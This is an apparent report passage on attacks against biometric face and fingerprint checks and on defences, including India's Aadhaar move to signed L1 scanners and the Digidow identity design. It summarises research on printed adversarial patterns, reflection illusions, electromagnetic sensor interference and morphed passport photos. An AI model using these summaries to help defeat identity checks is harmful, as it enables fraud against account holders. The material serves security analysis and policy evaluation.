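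### Patterns designed to survive a camera

An attacker can also put an adversarial example into the scene, such as a pattern printed on glasses, a sticker or a mask. The pattern has to work after several changes the attacker can't fully control. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and it blurs sharp differences between neighbouring dots. Turning the head stretches the pattern in the picture, and the room's lighting changes its colours. The sensor then adds noise, and face alignment resizes and rotates the result.

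To allow for this, the attacker looks for a pattern p that works well on average over many conditions c. If S(p, c) is the picture that the sensor takes, f the face model and t the victim's template, the aim is to choose the p that maximises

E_c [ similarity(f(S(p, c)), t) ]

where E_c means the average over the conditions. In practice, the attacker simulates a range of angles, distances, lighting and printing errors, and improves the average score.

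Suppose the match threshold is 0.301. One pattern scores 0.80 in ideal conditions and 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 in four others, for an average of 0.27. Another scores 0.45, 0.42, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.35, for an average of 0.40. The first pattern has the highest single score but passes in only one condition, while the second passes in all five. The attacker wants the highest chance of passing the threshold, and uses the average as a substitute because it's easier to calculate with.

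Mahmood Sharif and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in 2016 with patterned spectacle frames made on an ordinary printer. They optimised each pattern over several photos of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns and printable colours. In six impersonation trials, the model identified the wearer as the target in about 16% to 100% of pictures. The researchers had full access to the models, which chose between only 10 or 143 known people. A bank's matcher is harder to attack, because the picture has to score above a strict threshold against one particular template.

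Later researchers accounted for more physical conditions. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey that traces this line of research to the spectacle frames, describes a method that models lens colour errors, the bending of stickers and changes in light. It also describes textured three-dimensional shapes that evaded four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) explains that an attacker can 3D-print such a shape and wear it on the face. A worn shape has real depth, so a check for flat surfaces wouldn't catch it. The same paper notes that physical attacks often need special equipment, fabrication or a pattern made for one person.

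An attacker can show a pattern on a phone screen instead of printing it, as Leonenkova and colleagues did to hide an enrolled person from a commercial camera. They generated the patterns from an uploaded photo and did not need to know the camera's model. Because this attack avoids recognition rather than impersonating anyone, it wouldn't get a thief through a login, but it could help someone open a second account at a bank that checks new customers against existing ones.

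In the main experiment in *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka attempted impersonation by using a pane of glass to reflect one person's face over another's, a stage illusion known as Pepper's ghost. They tested five face models on 8,482 frames at a false match rate (FMR) of 5%.

| Model | Accepted as someone else | Accepted as the reflected person | Accepted as an uninvolved third person |
|---|---|---|---|
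| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 25.34% |
| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 20.35% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.08% |

The high figure for ArcFace overstates the practical risk. A bank compares a selfie with one customer's template, so an attacker gains little from resembling an unrelated third person. The thresholds were also very loose, since an FMR of 5% is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 that NIST allows. At an FMR of 1%, ArcFace accepted no frames as the reflected person, though buffalo_l still accepted 7.26%.

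The experiment provides little evidence about evading PAD, because the detectors already accepted most of the laptop pictures without a reflection. For two of the three detectors, adding the reflection lowered the acceptance rate. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that tests with living people would lead to the same conclusions. That seems too confident, particularly since they didn't test a camera that measures depth with projected light.

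### Interference before the picture becomes digital

Signing inside the sensor chip protects the picture only after it has become numbers. Light first creates small electrical signals, which the chip amplifies and converts to digital values. If V is the signal from the scene and an attacker adds interference e, the conversion Q produces

R = Q(V + e)

and the chip signs R. The signature is valid because nobody altered the data after the conversion.

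In 2022 Sebastian Köhler and colleagues at Oxford used electromagnetic signals to control the brightness of individual pixels in CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and some professional cameras. They also disrupted an automatic barcode scanner. Phones use CMOS sensors, which usually convert the pixel signals to numbers on the chip, so an attacker has a shorter analogue path to interfere with.

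Phones are still vulnerable to cruder interference. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, held a coil close to the front of an unopened Samsung phone while it filmed pictures of 50 people displayed on a laptop. The interference created moving vertical lines in the video, which they attribute to disturbed timing in the sensor's readout. Their equipment cost about $3,400, and they estimate that a cheaper setup would cost about $400.

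They measured how often face models then failed to match a person with themselves at an FMR of 0.1%. The failure rate of the commercial matcher VeriLook rose from zero to 22%, or 11 of the 50 people. DINOv3, a general image model not specialised for faces, failed every time. Two modern face models, buffalo_l and antelopev2, had no failures. The failure rates of three other models rose slightly, from 5–6% to about 8%.

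The researchers calculated these rates by comparing frames from the same video clip, while a real login compares a new picture with a template from an earlier day. They also set their thresholds using 1,225 pairs of different people, so the threshold for 0.1% depended on about one pair. The safest conclusion is that interference can stop some matchers from working on an ordinary phone.

The evidence that it can make one person pass for another is much weaker. At an FMR of 5%, three models accepted between 88% and 96% of the disturbed faces as somebody else in the group. But if each of 49 comparisons has an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is

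1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 92%

so a threshold that loose could produce similar numbers without any interference. At 0.1%, only two models accepted any, at 14% and 2%.

A bank could still lose money from failed matches if it responds by offering an easier check, such as a code by text message. An attacker who has the customer's phone could then use interference to force the easier check. The bank can prevent this by making the alternative at least as strong as the face check. Sensor makers could add shielding, or detect interference with the covered pixels that many sensors have at their edges. No light reaches these pixels, so unusual values in them would be a sign of interference.

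### How repeated attempts add up

NIST's recommended limit for the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is 7%, but an attacker who fails can often try again. NIST's guidelines allow five failures in a row, or ten if the system has adequate PAD, before the system has to slow the user down. At the 7% limit, if each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

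1 − (1 − 0.07)ⁿ

This gives about a 30% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 52% in ten. PAD that only just meets the limit could therefore admit a persistent attacker about half the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker uses the same fake against the same customer and software. If a mask has the wrong proportions, it will probably fail every time. But the attacker may also learn from each failure and adjust the lighting or the angle. The table compares three cases with the same 7% success rate on the first attempt.

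| How the chance of success varies | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has an independent 7% chance | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| The fake works 70% of the time against one customer in ten, and never against the others | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 7 percentage points each time | 7% | 70% | Over 99% |

In the *Ghost Attack* data, the successes were concentrated in certain pairs of faces. The buffalo_l model accepted 9.3% of the frames, and each of the 100 videos had about 85 frames. If the frames had been independent, practically every video would have contained an accepted one, but Fitzsimmons and Czajka found one in only 27 videos. Frames from one video are more alike than separate login attempts, so real attempts should be less correlated than these frames but not fully independent.

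A limit per customer also does little against an attacker with a long list of victims. One attempt against each of 100 customers gives seven successes on average, whether or not repeated attempts on the same customer are independent. Signing sensors help here because the bank can count how many different customers' faces one sensor has presented. PAD tests would also be more informative if they reported how often a fake succeeds within five or ten attempts, and how unevenly the successes are spread across victims.

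### A genuine person in front of a genuine sensor

Some frauds work with a real face and real data. If a fraudster uses their own face and someone else's documents to open an account, the bank stores the fraudster's template under the victim's name, and every later login correctly matches a living person to their own template. The bank can only prevent this at enrolment, for example by comparing the selfie with the passport chip's photo, which the issuing country has signed.

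That comparison is weaker against someone who looks like the passport's owner. *Mobile ID World's DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system in RIVR falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen ones. At that ratio, a system with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs would have an FMR of roughly 1 in 900 for similar ones. Only Paravision's system stayed below 1 in 10,000 for similar people. A thief with many stolen passports can pick the one whose photo looks most like them.

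The passport photo itself may also be false. A morph is a picture that blends two people's faces so that both can use the same document. If their embeddings a and b have length one, an ideal morph would lie halfway between them, and its similarity to each would be

√((1 + a · b) / 2)

For two unrelated people with a · b = 0, this is about 0.71, far above typical thresholds. Real morphs are less precise. Fitzsimmons and Czajka made simple digital morphs for comparison, and at an FMR of 5% the most vulnerable of their five models matched both people in 29.5% of cases, while the other four did so in 5% or less. In 2018, however, an activist from the German group Peng! obtained a real passport with a photo that blended her face with that of the politician Federica Mogherini. Since May 2025, Germany has required passport photos to be taken at the passport office or sent electronically by a registered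 photographer, which makes it harder for applicants to submit a morph.

In a coercion attack, the enrolment, the face and the sensor are all genuine. In 2021 a court in Nanning, China, convicted a man who had used his former girlfriend's finger to unlock her phone while she slept, then lifted her eyelids to pass a face check. He took about 150,000 yuan (roughly $23,500). PAD would correctly have detected a living person. Face ID checks that the eyes are directed at the phone, which might have stopped him, but it wouldn't protect someone who is threatened into looking.

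Delays and payment limits give a victim time to get help. For example, when a device is away from familiar places, Apple's Stolen Device Protection can require an hour's wait and a second biometric check before someone changes important security settings. A bank could do the same for large payments to new recipients. This would also help customers whom a fraudster has tricked into approving a payment, as would showing the amount and recipient on screen before the face check.

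A willing accomplice is even harder to stop, because the person in front of the camera doesn't want help. Someone can open an account with their own face and sell access to it, or pass each new face check when a buyer asks. World's Orb signs its images of people's eyes, but in 2023 news outlets reported that buyers in China were paying other people to register and hand over their World IDs. More frequent face checks make such accounts less convenient to use, but the seller can keep passing them for a fee. To find these accounts, the bank has to look at activity after login, such as money that arrives from many strangers and leaves within minutes.

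## Coverage, privacy and control when signed capture is required

A bank that accepts only signed selfies turns away every customer whose phone can't sign one. India has probably learned more about the effects of such a rule than any other country. Since 2017 it has required scanners to sign the fingerprints and iris images they send to its national identity system, which people use to collect benefits, withdraw cash and get SIM cards.

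### Registered devices in India

India's Aadhaar system, run by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face. It has about 1.34 billion holders and has completed more than 170 billion checks, according to a government press release, PIB's *UIDAI enabling multi modal authentication facilitating periodic updation and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). Taking part is becoming harder to avoid. The government decided to require a biometric check for subsidised cooking gas from 1 October 2026, according to Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (2026).

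In many checks, a shopkeeper, clerk or bank agent holds out a scanner, the person touches it, and the data goes to UIDAI for comparison with the record from enrolment. UIDAI therefore has to trust a huge number of scanners that it doesn't own. UIDAI's *Biometric Devices* describes the registered device, which UIDAI chose in 2017 to address this problem. Each registered device has a unique identifier and signs the biometric data with a key from its provider, to stop anyone from sending in a stored fingerprint.

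Biometric Update's *UIDAI extends deadline for new security key for biometric authentication devices* reports that UIDAI postponed the new key requirement because manufacturers and agencies wanted more time. India had about 11.5 million scanners at the time. UIDAI also set a charge of 0.30 rupees for each check on an unregistered scanner.

Registered devices come in two levels. In a Level 0 (L0) device, software on the host computer or phone encrypts the data and stores the key. In a Level 1 (L1) device, an enclave does both. Under UIDAI's specification, neither the host's programs nor its users may have any way to obtain the private key "or inject biometrics".

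This makes a large difference for a scanner that plugs into a shop's computer. With L0, malware on the computer could replace the fingerprint before the software signs it, or copy the key and use it elsewhere. With L1, the computer receives a packet that the scanner has already signed and encrypted. The sensor still passes its reading to the enclave, but an attacker would have to open the scanner to reach that link.

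### Five deadlines for one change

UIDAI certified the first L1 fingerprint scanners in October 2022. Three months later, it told agencies to stop using L0 fingerprint scanners by mid-2024 (*Phase out of existing fingerprint L0 Registered Devices from Aadhaar authentication ecosystem*, 2023). At the time, every fingerprint scanner in general use was L0. UIDAI moved the deadline four times.

| Date of UIDAI's letter | Last day for L0 fingerprint scanners |
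|---|---|
| January 2023 | 30 June 2024 |
| June 2024 | 30 September 2024 |
| September 2024 | 31 December 2024 |
| November 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
| March 2025 | 30 June 2025 |

In its September 2024 letter, *Phase out of existing L0 Registered Devices from Aadhaar Authentication ecosystem*, UIDAI gave the agencies' state of preparedness as its reason for waiting, but it stopped approving new L0 fingerprint devices from 1 October 2024.

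The last extension, UIDAI's *Phase out of existing L0 fingerprint registered devices from Aadhaar authentication ecosystem* (2025), set separate dates for 32 models. One model's certificate had expired in April 2020. UIDAI had planned to block that model on 30 September 2024, but the letter postponed this to 1 May 2025. Blocking a scanner in a remote shop also cuts off the people who rely on it, so UIDAI had to keep accepting weak scanners for years after it could identify them.

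UIDAI now says it has completed the move to L1 for fingerprints, but it has not done so for irises. The 2023 letter allowed L0 iris scanners to stay in use because they were "relatively more secure", without explaining why. Iris images are probably harder to collect than fingerprints, but L0 software protects no better against an injected iris image than against an injected fingerprint. UIDAI's *Introduction of L1 Compliant Iris Authentication Registered Devices in Aadhaar Authentication Ecosystem* (2025) announced L1 iris scanners that also check for fake irises. L0 models with expired certificates had to be withdrawn by the end of 2025, but UIDAI said it would set the final date for the others in a later notice. The lists it uploaded in May 2026 show L1 models for fingerprints and L0 models for irises.

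### Artificial fingers and the fraud record

The best-known frauds involve the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System (AePS), through which people without a nearby bank branch withdraw cash from a local agent. They give their Aadhaar number and touch the agent's scanner. IANS's *Aadhaar-based cash deposits jump 42-fold in four years, RBI report shows* (2026) reports 550 to 630 million withdrawals every six months. The average withdrawal is about 2,700 rupees.

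Thieves have used artificial fingers to steal from these accounts. According to Biometric Update's *India envisages additional measures against growing Aadhaar-enabled payments fraud*, the home ministry told a parliamentary committee about "dummy fingers or rubber fingers". The Ministry of Finance's *Cyber Fraud* (2024) quotes the central bank as tracing most AePS fraud to Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints taken from other sources, mainly land and property records.

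This is a presentation attack, and an L1 scanner would sign the artificial finger just as an L0 scanner would. UIDAI therefore added liveness checks. Fingerprint matching can work from a minutiae record, a list of the points where ridges end or split, but there is little in such a list to show whether the finger was alive. The Ministry of Finance's *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023) describes a scheme in which the scanner sends an image of the finger along with the list, and a machine-learning model at UIDAI checks for signs of a fake. In 2025 UIDAI also introduced fake-finger detection in the L1 scanners. India has combined signed capture with checks on the content, but UIDAI's description of the checks gives no error rates.

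Other measures were unrelated to the sensor. The operator of AePS capped combined withdrawals and merchant payments at 50,000 rupees a month, and customers can lock their biometrics. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Biometric Cloning for Financial Fraud* (2024) adds that agents must now pass their own biometric check for every transaction.

The government has published several counts of fraud, but none covers the years before and after the change in the same way, so it is hard to tell whether the change reduced fraud.

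| Period | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2021 to March 2022 | Complaints about AePS to the central bank's ombudsman | 293 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | Complaints about AePS to the central bank's ombudsman | 1,829 |
| Total up to July 2024 | AePS frauds that citizens reported on the national cybercrime portal | About 29,000 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | AePS and other Aadhaar frauds that banks reported | 366 |
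| April 2025 to March 2026 | AePS and other Aadhaar frauds that banks reported | 3,319 |

The ombudsman's daily number of complaints rose about 2.4-fold, but the scheme had only just begun, and a complaint about AePS need not concern fraud. The banks' figures show a ninefold increase in the year when L1 scanners finally replaced L0 ones. This doesn't show that the new scanners failed, because the table in the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) has no AePS figures before April 2024, and the reporting rules changed in July 2024. Banks now report a payment fraud only if they conclude that someone committed it against the bank. Under the new rules, the total for all digital payments fell by 98%, from 293,239 cases in 2023–24 to 5,997 in 2025–26, but this doesn't mean that fraud itself fell by that much.

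Even figures for the same period can disagree. Biometric Update's *India’s Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases* reports that AePS accounted for 11% of online financial fraud in 2023, when the national helpline received 1.3 million complaints. If the 11% refers to complaints, that is about 143,000 cases, almost five times the total the home ministry later gave parliament, so the two figures presumably measure different things. The ministry also said that the national crime statistics have no separate category for biometric cloning.

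UIDAI and the banks should be able to make a better comparison by calculating confirmed frauds per million withdrawals for L0 and L1 fingerprint scanners in the same months and districts. The two types operated side by side for more than two years, and every registered device has an identifier.

Fraud has continued since the migration. In October 2026 Delhi police arrested two men who had allegedly run fake health camps to collect villagers' Aadhaar numbers and biometrics, then used them to activate more than 3,000 SIM cards in a year. Police linked the cards to more than 20 fraud complaints, worth about 26 million rupees, according to Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026). If the camps used certified scanners, the signatures would have been genuine and checking them would not have detected the fraud.

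### People whose fingerprints fail

Age and manual labour wear fingerprints down, so the people who most need welfare payments are often the hardest to recognise. In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that 12% of checks for government services failed. According to Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*, the success rate for these services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013, while the rate for private services such as banks had improved.

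Biometric Update's *L1 biometric device certification now mandatory for Aadhaar authentication* describes a stricter standard for certification, under which a fingerprint scanner must wrongly reject fewer than 2% of genuine users at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. L1 certification also includes a rejection test with at least 5,000 people. The 12% isn't directly comparable, because real checks also fail for reasons such as a bad connection. But even if only 2% of first attempts failed across 600 million withdrawals, customers would have to try again or go without cash about 12 million times every half-year.

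The move to L1 could have increased or reduced rejections. A liveness check can also reject a genuine finger, while a newer sensor may read worn ridges better. Some of the old scanners were very poor. In late 2022 UIDAI told agencies to find and remove L0 devices that succeeded in fewer than 30% of checks or were more than five years old.

Official figures don't establish how many people lose benefits because biometric checks fail. In July 2025 a parliamentary committee heard that high failure rates could exclude eligible people from welfare schemes (Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny*). A member of parliament then asked whether the government had surveyed how many people had wrongly lost benefits. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), lists alternatives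 for when a fingerprint check fails but cites no survey. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* criticises the lack of published failure rates for different groups of people.

The most careful evidence comes from food subsidies in India's largest welfare programme. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used randomised and natural experiments to study stricter biometric requirements there. They found that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed this harm mainly to decisions about how to manage the transition. The economist Jean Drèze and others dispute the finding on corruption, arguing in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that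 the study produced no experimental evidence that biometric checks reduced the diversion of food.

The study measured the effect of requiring biometrics, not signed capture. But a bank that introduces signed capture must also choose how quickly to cut off the old method. This makes UIDAI's repeated postponements look more reasonable.

### Certified scanners and phones that people own

India could make this change partly because an authority decides which scanners are accepted, and organisations pay for them. If a village agent serves 500 customers, one new scanner gives them all signed capture. A bank that relied on those customers' own phones would need up to 500 new phones, and couldn't order anyone to buy one.

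Like hardware, launch restrictions can limit coverage, as they did for Apple Reference Image in the European Union and China. If a global bank required something similar for logins, its coverage would depend on regulators and on one company's launch decisions.

Aadhaar is moving partly towards phones. Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* reports 193.6 million face checks in July 2025, up from 57.7 million a year earlier. Face checks avoid the problem of worn fingerprints, and the government recommends them especially for older people and manual labourers. But when the checks run on an ordinary phone, UIDAI can no longer rely on a scanner built and certified for this one purpose.

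### When one customer in ten uses another route

Suppose a bank has a million customers and criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to get past its face check. With unsigned selfies, 5% of attempts succeed, which means 500 frauds a year, compared with 0.5% for signed selfies. Nine in ten customers have phones that can sign, and the bank lets the rest send unsigned selfies.

The bank might expect the new success rate to be the average of the two routes:

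0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%

That would reduce the number of frauds from 500 to 95. But the average applies only if criminals pick victims without regard to their phones and then have to use the victim's normal route. If anyone can claim to have an old phone, a criminal will do so every time, and the success rate is the larger of the two:

max(0.5%, 5%) = 5%

So the bank could equip 90% of its customers and prevent no fraud at all.

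| How the bank guards the unsigned route | Success rate | Frauds a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may use it | 5% | 500 |
| Only customers with old phones may use it, and criminals can't tell who they are | 0.95% | 95 |
| Only customers with old phones may use it, and criminals can tell who they are | 5% | 500 |
| Anyone may use it, but a further check stops four in five of the attacks that would have succeeded | 1% | 100 |

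The third case is the most unfair. The bank has as many frauds as before, but all of them now affect the 100,000 customers with old phones. Their yearly risk rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, while everyone else becomes safer.

The bank can also limit what a criminal gains. If a successful fraud brings in $1,000, an attempt is worth $50 on average on the unsigned route and $5 on the signed route. Limiting unsigned payments to $100 reduces the value of an unsigned attempt to $5 as well, but honest customers with old phones then can't pay their rent in one transfer. India's monthly cap on AePS applies to everyone, which spreads the inconvenience. Its planned surcharge for checks on L0 scanners was also fairer in one respect, because UIDAI would have charged the organisations that used the scanners rather than the people being scanned.

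By law, organisations that use Aadhaar checks must tell people about other ways to identify themselves and may not refuse a service to someone who can't pass. UIDAI asks them to log every exception so that nobody can later deny having made it. Investigators can use the log after a fraud, but preventing fraud requires an alternative that is about as hard to cheat as the fingerprint check. Aadhaar's alternatives include another biometric, a one-time code and a comparison of personal details, which differ greatly in how hard they are to cheat.

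### Who decides which devices count

The certificate that lets a bank recognise a genuine sensor also lets the issuer decide which sensors can be used. On 1 July 2025 UIDAI was due to block 20 scanner models whose certificates were all still valid, three of them until 29 November 2026. An organisation that bought scanners relying on those dates stood to lose up to 17 months of use.

UIDAI had good grounds for withdrawing approval early in this case. It had announced the end of L0 in January 2023, and an authority that had to honour every certificate until it expired would have to keep accepting scanners it knew were weak. Authorities seem to need this power, but they can differ in how much notice they give owners, whether they publish the technical requirements, and whether they let new manufacturers apply. India does fairly well on the last two, since a government body tests scanners from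 many companies against a common specification. Apple certifies only its own sensors. A bank could accept several makers' root keys to avoid depending on one company, but customers of a small maker would still have to wait for the bank to add that maker's key.

Requiring signed capture may also exclude people with old, repaired or modified phones. Apple links each camera sensor to the phone's security processor at the factory, so a replacement camera would presumably fail the check unless Apple recorded the new pair. A phone with a different operating system installed may also fail an attestation that covers the software, even if its camera sends genuine images.

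Signing in the sensor could help people who run modified software on their phones, because a bank that accepts raw data doesn't need to approve the operating system. That advantage disappears if the phone processes the picture before the bank receives it. A bank could also refuse modified phones to avoid support calls, since the cryptography doesn't require it to accept them.

### What a signed picture gives away

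If a phone's sensor uses the same key everywhere, any two companies that compare records can see that two accounts belong to the same phone, even if the names differ. Because a phone is personal, its key comes close to identifying its owner. A shared scanner's key reveals less because it identifies the shop, and hundreds of people may have used the scanner.

Gregory credits Apple with a reference image system that doesn't publicly tie trust in a picture to the photographer's identity or need location data. The system protects photographers' privacy less well from Apple itself. Husain and Nguyen point out that, under Apple's privacy notice, its processing servers send the company sensor identifiers and some photo metadata, and Apple may keep some device information as business records after the user turns the feature off.

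For logins, a sensor could use a different key for each bank. Each bank could then count attempts from one device, but the banks couldn't combine their lists. This would protect honest customers from being tracked across banks. It would also stop the banks from making a stolen key less profitable by enforcing a shared limit on attempts. Designers can't fully have both this privacy and a shared limit without a trusted party that can see which keys belong to the same device.

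A signature authenticates a picture but does not hide it, as Husain and Nguyen stress. Apple encrypts the signed raw picture on its way to the servers, but the approved program there has to decrypt it to produce a viewable photo. An L1 scanner in India encrypts fingerprints before the shop's computer receives them, but the centre has to read them to compare them.

Signatures could make a bank's archive of selfies a more attractive target. The nonce stops a thief from using an old selfie for a new login, but the thief could still use the signature to verify that the stolen picture is an authentic image of the customer. Husain and Nguyen argue that raw pictures with verified origins and detailed metadata would also be unusually valuable for training AI models, though they don't claim that Apple uses them for this. The bank could reduce the risk by deleting the picture and keeping the signature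 and a hash, but it could then no longer re-examine a disputed selfie.

The number of parties to trust can also grow. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple announced in June 2026 that it was extending its private cloud to Google's data centres, using Intel's TDX and protected graphics processors from NVIDIA. This adds independent hardware checks, but also more suppliers whose mistakes could expose the data.

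Gregory also describes how a bystander remains in the reference image after someone edits them out of the ordinary photo. This would help a journalist check for manipulation, but the bystander may strongly object to the loss of privacy.

### Sensors that belong to someone else

In the cases discussed so far, the person being checked has mostly had to prove something to an organisation. At a shop counter or office door, the person also has reason to distrust the sensor, because its owner could store every face it captures. In *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World*, Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025) propose Digidow, a system in which the sensor must also prove to the person that it can be trusted.

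Each person has a personal identity agent, a program that holds their template and credentials. It can run on a home server, a phone or a rented cloud machine. Opening an office door would work like this:

1. The agent expects its owner to approach the door and finds the camera there in a public directory.
2. It checks the camera's attestation. The camera must be running published software that provides genuine readings, stores no biometric data permanently, and sends nothing to anyone except the agents of the people in front of it.
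3. If satisfied, the agent registers with the camera for a limited time and sends it the template, along with a credential from an authority that has confirmed whose template it is.
4. The owner arrives. The camera compares the face with the registered templates and sends a signed confirmation to the matching agent.
5. The agent decides whether to continue. If so, it passes the confirmation to the door's verifier, with only the details the verifier needs, such as proof of employment.
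6. The verifier checks the credentials and the camera's signature, then opens the door.

The order of the steps lets the agent stop after the fourth, before the verifier has learned who is at the door. Aadhaar doesn't give the person that choice. There is also no central database of templates. Mayrhofer and colleagues consider such a database dangerous because one breach could expose everyone, and because its operator can shut a person out of many services at once by refusing to identify them.

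The design is also meant to prevent tracking. Agents communicate over Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, and download the directory for a whole postcode area to avoid revealing which door they are looking for. Each authority that issues biometric credentials knows a person by a different pseudonym. Keys and signatures could also be used to track people, so an agent should avoid passing on anything that would let two verifiers recognise the same person.

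The weak point is the third step, in which the agent sends a template to a camera that somebody else owns. Mayrhofer and colleagues accept this because methods for comparing templates without revealing them are still too slow and inaccurate. They assume the camera's secure hardware "works as specified and is not broken". But the camera's owner can open it in private, just as a fraudster can open a phone. If the hardware fails, the owner could collect the template of everyone whose agent registers and sign false confirmations. Publishing the software in a form that others can rebuild and compare would at least let experts examine the code the attestation refers to.

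The researchers admit that most people lack the skill or wish to maintain a secure server for the agent. They suggest using a cloud provider with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP instead, but researchers with physical access to the machine have since defeated both protections.

Mayrhofer and colleagues built a working prototype and used Tamarin, a protocol-checking tool, to prove that the design meets its security goals under their assumptions, but they have not yet proved the privacy goals. A transaction takes up to a few seconds, which is acceptable for an office door but too slow for a busy underground station. The agent has to be online, so the building needs another way to let in people whose agent isn't running, and its owner has to make that way in just as secure.
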